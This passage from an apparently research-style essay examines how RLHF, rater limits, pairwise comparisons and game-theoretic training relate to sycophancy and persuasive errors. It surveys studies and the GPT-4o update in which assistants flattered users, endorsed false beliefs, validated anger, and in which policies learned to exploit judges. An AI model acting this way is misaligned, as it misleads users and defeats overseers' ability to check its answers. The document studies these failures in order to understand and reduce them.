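If raters check a share $c$ of answers, each extra point of accuracy adds $c$ points of approval, and each extra point of persuasiveness adds $1-c$. When they check 80% of answers, raising accuracy by 20 points adds 16 points of approval, while raising persuasiveness by 20 points adds 4. When they check 10%, the gains are 2 and 18. An assistant trained on some questions that raters usually check and others that they rarely check could become more truthful on the first kind and more persuasive on the second.

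In the shop, $c$ was zero, as it was for the reward model that never saw the story. In the corrected experiment, the reward model had the text, and the policy could improve by reading it. A benchmark of questions with well-known answers mostly measures the first kind of claim, so a model can score well on it while behaving worse on the second.

The model is too simple because it treats $c$ as fixed. If $c$ were fixed, $a$ and $b$ would rise together as answers became more convincing, but in the programming task $b$ rose by 18 points and $a$ barely moved. The obvious explanation is that $c$ fell because the trained policy's code was harder to read and its mistakes no longer showed up in the tests that raters wrote. Training therefore made the raters' checks less effective as well as making the answers more appealing.

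Preference training doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty. An appendix to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares six public models, some trained only by imitation and others further trained with DPO. The DPO models faked answers slightly less, but the difference was well within chance. With so few models, the comparison could miss a moderate effect, and faking an answer to get through a safety evaluation is different from trying to win a rater's approval.

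The errors that survive also depend on what raters can check. A rater can catch a made-up clause 12 by looking it up, but has to read the rest of the lease to find an exception the assistant never mentioned. Tools that verify quotations should therefore reduce made-up evidence and leave omission as the main way for a wrong answer to pass, much as in the consultancy experiments.

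## Whether the comparison explains sycophancy

A rater who can't check an answer may still have an opinion about what it should be. Suppose a landlord is sure he can keep the deposit, his tenant is sure the faded paint is ordinary wear, and each tells the assistant so. A sycophantic assistant will agree with both. Both will probably rate its answers highly, although one of them was told something false.

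Training can teach sycophancy only if the policy can infer what the rater believes and agreeing with the rater raises approval. The lack of an opposing advocate matters because it leaves nobody to tell the landlord about clause 31.

In the first consultancy experiments, the experimenter picked the consultant's side, and few judges had an opinion the consultant could agree with. A sycophantic assistant argues for what the judge already believes, so the judge in effect picks the side. If users are right 70% of the time, an assistant that always agrees with them is also right 70% of the time, and its answers add nothing to what they already believed. Whether RLHF produces such an assistant depends on what raters reward, which those experiments did not measure.

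### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which much of the later work builds on. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, and Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. If users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

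All five assistants were trained on human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback made them sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

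Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that case by asking people and reward models to choose between a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake and one that corrected it. Both tended to prefer the correction, but they chose the sycophantic answer a "non-negligible fraction of the time".

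Stronger optimisation against the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The researchers made a second version of this reward model by adding to its input a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When each version picked the best of several answers, the second picked more truthful ones. The two versions had the same parameters, so the original could to some extent recognise the more truthful answer and still scored it lower. A consultancy judge, by contrast, can't tell when the answer is false.

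### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the exact solution given earlier, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a question in which the user has revealed a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

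$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The share of answers that agree rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If 30% of answers agree at the start and each of them scores 0.1 more than any correction, the share rises to 41% at $\beta = 0.2$ and to 76% at $\beta = 0.05$. If each correction scores 0.1 more instead, the share falls to 21% and 5%, respectively.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune to the effect. This holds for mild training, but strong training can overcome the immunity. With the same lead of 0.1, agreeing answers rise from 1% to 60% at $\beta = 0.02$.

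The next step is to find where the lead comes from. Under mild training, the share of agreeing answers rises if they have a higher average reward than the corrections. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap between the two averages equals the average of

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}$$

over all pairs of an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. This is positive when raters lean towards agreement, but a simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Imagine that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average is slightly negative, and mild training would make the model less sycophantic.

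Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistake to each question, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of N answers from a model trained only by imitation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

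The same reward can therefore make a model less sycophantic on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, which may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy increase and others decrease. The 30–40% figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers instructed a model to agree with the user or correct them, and instructed answers may score differently from spontaneous ones.

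Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person is most likely to share the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT collects ratings from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

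OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its more detailed second account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that the changes weakened the primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

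*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the update's sycophancy. OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style, without mentioning sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked the new version in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product in live use, and OpenAI released it.

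Like the new reward, those A/B tests recorded users' immediate reactions. If users reward agreement, sycophancy will look like an improvement in a test of whether they like the model.

The episode supports the theory of amplification better than the comparison with consultancy, because a user can enjoy hearing that their anger is justified without believing a false claim. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

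### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should show little of it before anyone rates their answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training.

They used three tests. The first, SycEval, counts how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it. The second counts how often the model shares the opinion that a user has just expressed about philosophy, politics or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice, and scores whether an answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage:

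| Test | Model | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
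| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards, so raters' fondness for agreement probably does not explain it.

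Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to change how sycophantic a model's answers were, then measured how strongly different training texts produced it. On average, imitation data and preference data produced it about equally strongly, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples.

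Two details make it more plausible that raters had an influence. First, in the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found. Second, a sizeable part of the imitation data was written by larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Raters' tastes may therefore have reached the small models indirectly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out.

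Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the word covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. For each question that a model answered correctly, they measured its lead, meaning the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", naming the wrong answer, and measured the lead again. The drop is the *push*:

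$$\text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If it gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 10%, its lead is $\log 8$, about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 leaves its answer unchanged. At 60% and 30%, the lead is 0.7, and the same push makes it switch. Training after the text-prediction stage multiplied models' typical leads by 2 to 20, so a model may switch less often after this training even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

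Every model that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question. These models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was nearly always wrong, and later training largely preserved this ranking. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

The models mostly began giving in during a conversation after the text-prediction stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models largely kept their answers, while every later version gave in more often. If the reply also named a wrong answer, the later versions switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. When the same suggestion came with the original question, they switched on only 12–52%.

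In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two model families with a version from each training stage, models already gave in like this after imitation training. Preference training then reduced the behavior in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

Yang and colleagues had found that text-prediction models often gave way when a user disputed their answers, which seems to conflict with this. But users in that test gave reasons and citations, and the models answered in free text. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and looked only at a single-letter answer. A model may follow an argument that plausibly continues the text but ignore a plain "are you sure?"

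In both studies, much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The comparison with consultancy is about training on approval, so it can explain only the sycophancy that this training adds. In these small models, the training usually added little and sometimes reduced sycophancy.

### Whether more capable models are more sycophantic

Consultancy's third prediction was that the problem would worsen as models outgrow their raters. Some early studies fit this. Shapira and colleagues cite several that found sycophancy rising with model size, and Yao and colleagues describe one from 2023 that found the same in Google's PaLM models. But that same year, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran an opinion test on OpenAI's text-prediction models and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was the least affected by users' suggestions among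 the five assistants they tested.

Yao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and a user's claim had a similar effect at every size. Their comparison does not support the prediction or suggest that larger models are less susceptible. The training recipe seems to matter more. Their version of Qwen2.5 trained as an assistant resisted a user's wrong suggestion much better when it had been confident, while most of the other models accepted the suggestion almost regardless of their confidence.

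In the table, all three released models share the user's opinion more than 90% of the time, which is high for 2026. But these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest commercial assistants behave. They also don't show a trend, because the tests differ from those of 2023.

Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a penalty for agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from raising the share of agreeing answers to a question:

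$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example where every agreeing answer leads by 0.1, the penalty is also 0.1. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy on test questions with known answers, but hard on questions where people need an assistant that knows more than they do. Measured sycophancy could therefore fall while the assistant remains sycophantic on questions where nobody can detect it.

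### Judges who already have an opinion

A direct test of the link between sycophancy and consultancy would reward a consultant for winning over judges whose opinions it knew. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues was a partial test, because its judges had prior views but the researchers did not reveal them to the experts. In that experiment, debate made the human judges more accurate and a lone consultant did not.

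The same study gave model judges opinions by instruction. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general view of a topic, then asked about a specific claim within it before and after the exchange:

| Instructed view | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92%, 75% | 91%, 93% |
| False | 11%, 21% | 13%, 8% |

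In both groups, the consultant moved some judges away from their starting view, whereas debate left judges slightly more attached to it, possibly because a debate gives every judge an argument for what it already believes. Other models behaved differently. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 4% to 20% among judges with the false view. Telling a model to believe something is also a poor substitute for an opinion, so these results are weaker evidence than the human ones.

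In these experiments, the experimenter assigned the consultant the true side half of the time, which is why it helped judges who held a false view. A sycophantic consultant would have chosen its side to please the judge, so it would never have argued the true side to those judges.

*Confirmation bias* examined what people do with an answer once they have begun to believe it. Its 106 freelance participants worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each of two options was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

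GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly and participants answered 74% correctly, so their research made them no more accurate than simply trusting GPT-4 would have. A second group, which also received research questions that GPT-4 had written, got 73% right. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer. Similarly, a landlord who searches the lease for "repainting" would find clause 12 and stop.

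In this experiment, people came to share the assistant's view, which is the reverse of sycophancy. But the same way of searching would protect a sycophantic answer at least as well, because the user believed it before asking.

The paper also reanalysed conversations from an earlier study in which people used a language model to answer factual questions. The reanalysis suggests that many of them answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. A rater who does this rewards sycophancy even if they don't like flattery. If the rater has an opinion on 60% of questions and is right on 80% of those, an assistant that is always correct wins approval on 88% of questions, missing out only on the 12% where the rater is wrong. An assistant that agrees with the rater whenever the rater has an opinion wins approval on every question.

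An opponent could help such a rater by casting doubt on the mistaken opinions. In a preliminary experiment with a weaker model, participants who read a short argument for each option answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The paper counts this as a failure to find a benefit, though one short argument per side is much less than a full debate.

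### Mistaken belief or a liking for agreement

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may share the user's misconception, or may prefer a supportive answer that saves the user embarrassment. A second adviser's opposing evidence would probably change the verdict only if the rater shares the misconception. If raters give higher marks to the more agreeable adviser, the second adviser will learn to be agreeable too.

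The preference data can't easily separate the two reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the user, even when the alternative was equally truthful, which suggests that raters like agreement. But GPT-4, rather than the raters, judged how truthful the answers were. A rater who shared the user's mistake would have thought the agreeing answer was more truthful, and the analysis would have given the same result.

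Other evidence more clearly suggests that sycophancy comes partly from preference rather than mistaken belief. The reward model chose better answers once the user asked for the truth, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain its earlier choices, and the GPT-4o update pleased users in ways that had little to do with facts. However, some of the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues gave up a wrong answer after hearing both cases, so at least part of what looks like stubborn preference is belief that can be corrected. Those judges were asked which statement was correct, though, not which answer they liked.

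Asking raters which of two answers they prefer, and also which is correct, would help show whether they reward sycophancy because they like agreement or because they mistake it for accuracy. If they prefer the answer that agrees with the user but recognize that it is wrong, the developer can reduce sycophancy by asking which answer is correct instead of which they prefer, without adding an opposing advocate. If they also judge the agreeing answer to be correct, they are mistaken, and someone has to show them the evidence against it.

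## Whether comparing two answers works like a debate

A second answer could supply the missing evidence. Raters often choose between two answers, so the confident "yes" that quotes clause 12 may appear beside a "no" that quotes clause 31. The rater then sees clause 31 without having to notice that the first answer left it out. Kenton and colleagues tried comparisons in their 2026 experiment for the same reason. They thought a judge who sees a correct solution might be harder to convince that an incorrect one is right.

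Consultancy would be a poor model of how people supply preference data if most comparisons worked this way, but a pair of answers lacks several things that a debate has.

Debaters are required to oppose each other, but two sampled answers need not disagree. Both usually come from the same policy, so if one misses clause 31, the other may well miss it too, and the rater has to choose between two answers with the same mistake.

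The answers also don't reply to each other. If the "yes" answer includes a claim that the walls had holes, there is no chance to respond by asking where the inspection report mentions any. A debater is also rewarded for exposing the opponent's error, whereas the policy is rewarded for writing something the rater likes better. In the standard recipe, even this competition between answers ends before the policy trains, because the reward model then scores each answer alone.

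### How often a right answer meets a wrong one

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the other. The share of pairs that contrast a right answer with a wrong one is

$$2p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$, 18% of pairs are mixed, with one right answer and one wrong. Both answers are right in 81% of pairs and both are wrong in 1%, so in 82% of pairs the choice depends on something other than whether the final answer is correct. The share of mixed pairs shrinks as the model improves, to 9.5% at $p = 0.95$ and 2% at $p = 0.99$.

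Pairs of two right answers or two wrong ones can still be useful, because one right answer can explain the lease better than the other, and one wrong answer can be less wrong than the other. But if raters choose the more confident of two right answers, the reward model may learn to favour confidence in wrong answers too.

Independence is a generous assumption, since some questions are harder than others. Let the chance of a right answer vary from question to question, with average $\bar p$ and variance $v$. The share of mixed pairs is then

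$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2v \;=\; 2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho = v/(\bar p(1-\bar p))$ is the correlation between the correctness of the two answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | Chance that a wrong answer faces a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 9% | 5.5% | 45% |
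| 0.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most for catching errors. Its top row shows that if mistakes were independent, a wrong answer would nearly always be paired with a right one, even though mixed pairs would be uncommon overall. Correlated mistakes remove this protection. A model that is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth never produces a mixed pair, and its mistakes are the systematic kind that an opponent would be most useful for catching.

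Developers can find more mixed pairs by sampling several answers to each question and showing raters two that disagree. This helps with questions that the policy sometimes gets right, but not if none of the samples mentions clause 31.

### Two cases written separately

The nearest tested analogue to a mixed pair is *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads two separately written cases for opposite answers. Arnesen and colleagues introduced it to find out how much of debate's advantage comes from rebuttal. They also tried *ensembled consultancy*, in which the judge assesses the two cases on separate occasions and the researchers average the results. These are the judge's accuracies on the story questions:

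| Arrangement | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

A question counted as easier if an early version of the debating model chose to defend the correct answer.

Double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case, made up seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Some of this gain came from having a case for each answer, and some from reading the two together. Double consultancy did as well as debate on easier questions and 3.7 points worse on harder ones, but there were just 150 or so harder questions, so that gap is only suggestive.

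This is good news for a rater who gets a mixed pair. But most pairs in ordinary preference data are not mixed, whereas double consultancy makes every pair mixed by design.

Double consultancy was also used only to test the consultants. In training, each consultant was rewarded for persuading the judge on its own, so the 75% result shows what a judge gains from seeing both cases but not what a model would learn from winning such comparisons. The judge's accuracy in double consultancy showed no upward trend as the consultants became more persuasive.

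Another experiment by Arnesen and colleagues separates the two effects. They trained new debaters and consultants to give a single speech. Neither side can reply without a second turn, so a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant.

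So training against an opponent seems to have made the arguments more useful, even though neither side responded to the other. But the opponent always defended the other answer. When a policy competes against its own samples, they often give the same answer.

People have also judged separately written arguments, with less encouraging results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers wrote a short argument for the right answer to each question and another for a tempting wrong one, and backed each with quotations from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could always see the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

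Judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, though adding the arguments had no clear effect. About a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. The researchers suspected that the arguments did not help because the format did not allow rebuttals of the opposing argument.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates in which writers added a rebuttal to each argument and judges had up to five minutes. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the rebuttals as well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

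Neither experiment had an arm in which the judge heard only one side, so these results don't show that two sides are no better than one. Even the judges without arguments had quotations chosen to support each answer, and in the first experiment judges did better with those quotations than with the story alone. If the lease works like the stories, a hurried rater would benefit from the second answer mainly because it points to clause 31, and less because of its reasoning.

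### Whether style counts for more in a comparison

When two answers agree on the substance, a rater who has to choose between them will choose based on something else. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* whether this makes comparisons easier to sway than separate scores, using four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges.

The researchers began with pairs of answers to general questions and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had the losing answer rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more agreeable, with instructions to keep its facts and errors unchanged, and asked the judges again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the two, but the order changed in only about 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately on a seven-point scale.

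In another test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the user's formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of pairs, depending on the judge. They declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairs when comparing the two answers directly, although the prompt offered that option.

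Tripathi and colleagues also paired a good answer with one that broke some of the instructions. Comparing the answers and scoring them separately both usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, separate scoring was hardly affected, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer had broken only one or two of the three instructions.

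These results concern model judges and mostly superficial instructions, so they may not apply to people checking facts. Tripathi and colleagues also acknowledge that separate scores can miss small but real differences, and that raters don't all use a scale in the same way. Still, there is some sign of a similar bias in people. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, ten extra words in an argument raised its chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. That experiment had no separate scores to compare with.

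*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) found that deliberate attacks were less successful at changing comparative verdicts than at changing absolute scores. Comparative judging may therefore be harder to manipulate outright than absolute scoring, but give more weight to tone. Training could exploit either weakness, so tests on fixed answers don't settle which kind of judging would be more reliable during training.

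Kenton and colleagues tried comparing two answers in training. Using the mathematics problems and frozen judge described earlier, they showed the judge two solutions from the same policy and asked which was better. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. They compared this with scoring solutions one at a time, using the same total number of judgements.

Comparisons made training towards the judge's preference more efficient, so the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. They didn't help the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons besides correctness. The training didn't use a fitted reward model, so information lost in fitting one can't explain the failure.

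One plausible explanation is that a comparison always has a loser. If the judge scores solutions one at a time and accepts two correct ones, both can earn full reward, and the policy gains nothing by making either more appealing. In a comparison, one of them must lose, so the policy can always gain from a more authoritative tone. The average reward stays at one half however good the solutions become. The pressure to win would be welcome if the judge chose on correctness, but the judge can't do that when both solutions are correct or share a mistake.

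The experiment was preliminary. It had no held-out problems, and the researchers didn't examine its solutions in detail. It is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the best case.

### How a single score can lose the contrast

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy using a reward model fitted to the raters' comparisons, and that model can fail to capture what the raters learned by seeing two answers together.

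Suppose that 30% of the policy's answers are right, 60% are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasively wrong. Suppose also that raters choose a right answer over a plainly wrong one 80% of the time, and a persuasively wrong answer over a plainly wrong one 95% of the time. When they compare a right answer with a persuasively wrong one, the contrast helps them, and they choose the right one 60% of the time.

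A Bradley–Terry reward model has to summarise all these choices with one score for each kind of answer. If plainly wrong answers score 0, the best fit gives right answers 1.57 and persuasively wrong answers 1.86. Persuasively wrong answers score highest, even though raters usually reject them when they see them beside right answers. This is because they were compared with plainly wrong answers twice as often as with right ones, and they beat the plainly wrong answers by a wider margin than right answers did.

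Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on which policy wrote the answers it learned from. Here, fresh comparisons could correct the scores. Once training has eliminated the plainly wrong answers, new pairs would compare the persuasive mistake with the right answer or with itself, and a refitted reward model would score the right answer 0.41 higher than the mistake. A developer who never collects new comparisons would keep the wrong ranking.

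The numbers are invented, and with a less lopsided set the right answer would score higher. The example shows that comparing two answers can help raters even when the policy's reward doesn't reflect that benefit.

### Training as a game between policies

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The policy's task is then to write answers that win against a rival policy. Writing $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that an answer from $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$, the aim is

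$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Munos and colleagues use a method they call Nash learning from human feedback to find a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. If both players use this policy, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

In practice, the rival is the policy itself or a mix of its versions. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" describes one algorithm in which the rival is a blend of the current policy and the starting one, and another in which it is an average of past versions. In self-play preference optimisation, the rival is the current policy. It writes several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that tend to beat the others more likely.

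One motive for these methods is that preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that no single set of scores can represent such preferences. In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues report this kind of inconsistency in two Llama 3 judges, which preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 8–11% of cases.

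The game also keeps the contrast that the reward model lost. With the invented numbers above, the right answer beats the plainly wrong one 80% of the time and the persuasively wrong one 60% of the time. Because it beats every alternative, the equilibrium is to give it every time, whereas the fitted scores favoured the persuasively wrong answer.

With a different rater, the same logic produces the opposite result. Suppose there is a persuasive falsehood $y^*$ that the judge prefers to every other answer, so that $P(y^* \succ y) > \tfrac12$ for all $y \neq y^*$. Take any policy $\pi$ that sometimes gives another answer. A rival that always answers $y^*$ beats it with probability

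$$P(y^* \succ \pi) \;=\; \tfrac12\,\pi(y^*) \;+\; \sum_{y \neq y^*} \pi(y)\,P(y^* \succ y) \;>\; \tfrac12$$

because the first term is a tie with itself and every term in the sum is a likely win. So $\pi$ can't be an equilibrium. The only policy that no rival beats is the one that always gives the falsehood.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that wins every pairwise vote. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if one exists, it is the unique equilibrium. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) extends this result to a wide range of related training objectives. The second paper calls this property desirable, but Liu, Long and colleagues worry that a model that always gives one answer, even a widely preferred one, can suppress minority preferences. If the goal is accuracy, the result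 is desirable only if the preferred answer is true.

Developers usually add the KL penalty to the game as well. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalised game still has exactly one equilibrium. The exact solution from the earlier discussion of training applies here too, with an answer's chance of winning in place of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}$$

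If the penalty is weak, a judge's slight preference for a persuasive falsehood is enough to make it the most common answer. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 98% of the time and the falsehood 2% of the time, and the judge prefers the falsehood in 55% of comparisons with the right answer. The falsehood's chance of winning is then 5 percentage points higher than the right answer's, whatever mixture of the two the rival gives. At equilibrium, the falsehood makes up 20% of answers when $\beta = 0.02$, 75% when $\beta = 0.01$, and nearly all when $\beta = 0.005$.

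Liu, Long and colleagues prove that under a common model of random rankings, the chance that one answer beats every alternative shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. When no answer does, the equilibrium mixes several. But if every version of the falsehood beats every right answer, the equilibrium may mix those versions and, by the same argument as before, never includes a right answer. Random rankings are also a poor model of a blind spot that raters share, such as a habit of stopping at clause 12.

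A debate has the same limit, because a falsehood wins if the judge still prefers it after every reply. But a debater can answer the persuasive "yes" by directing the judge to clause 31 before the judge decides, while a rival policy can only offer another answer, generated without access to the first.

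## Whether critique models supply an opponent

Like a debater, a critic reads an answer before responding to it, so it could point out the clause that the answer left out.

Adding a critic to RLHF can help the rater judge answers, so that fewer mistakes earn a reward. It can also change what the policy learns, because a bluff earns less reward if the critic is likely to expose it. The first effect doesn't guarantee the second, since training may move the policy towards mistakes that the critic misses. The early work measured only how much the critic helped the rater.

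### Critics that help human raters

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either without help or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

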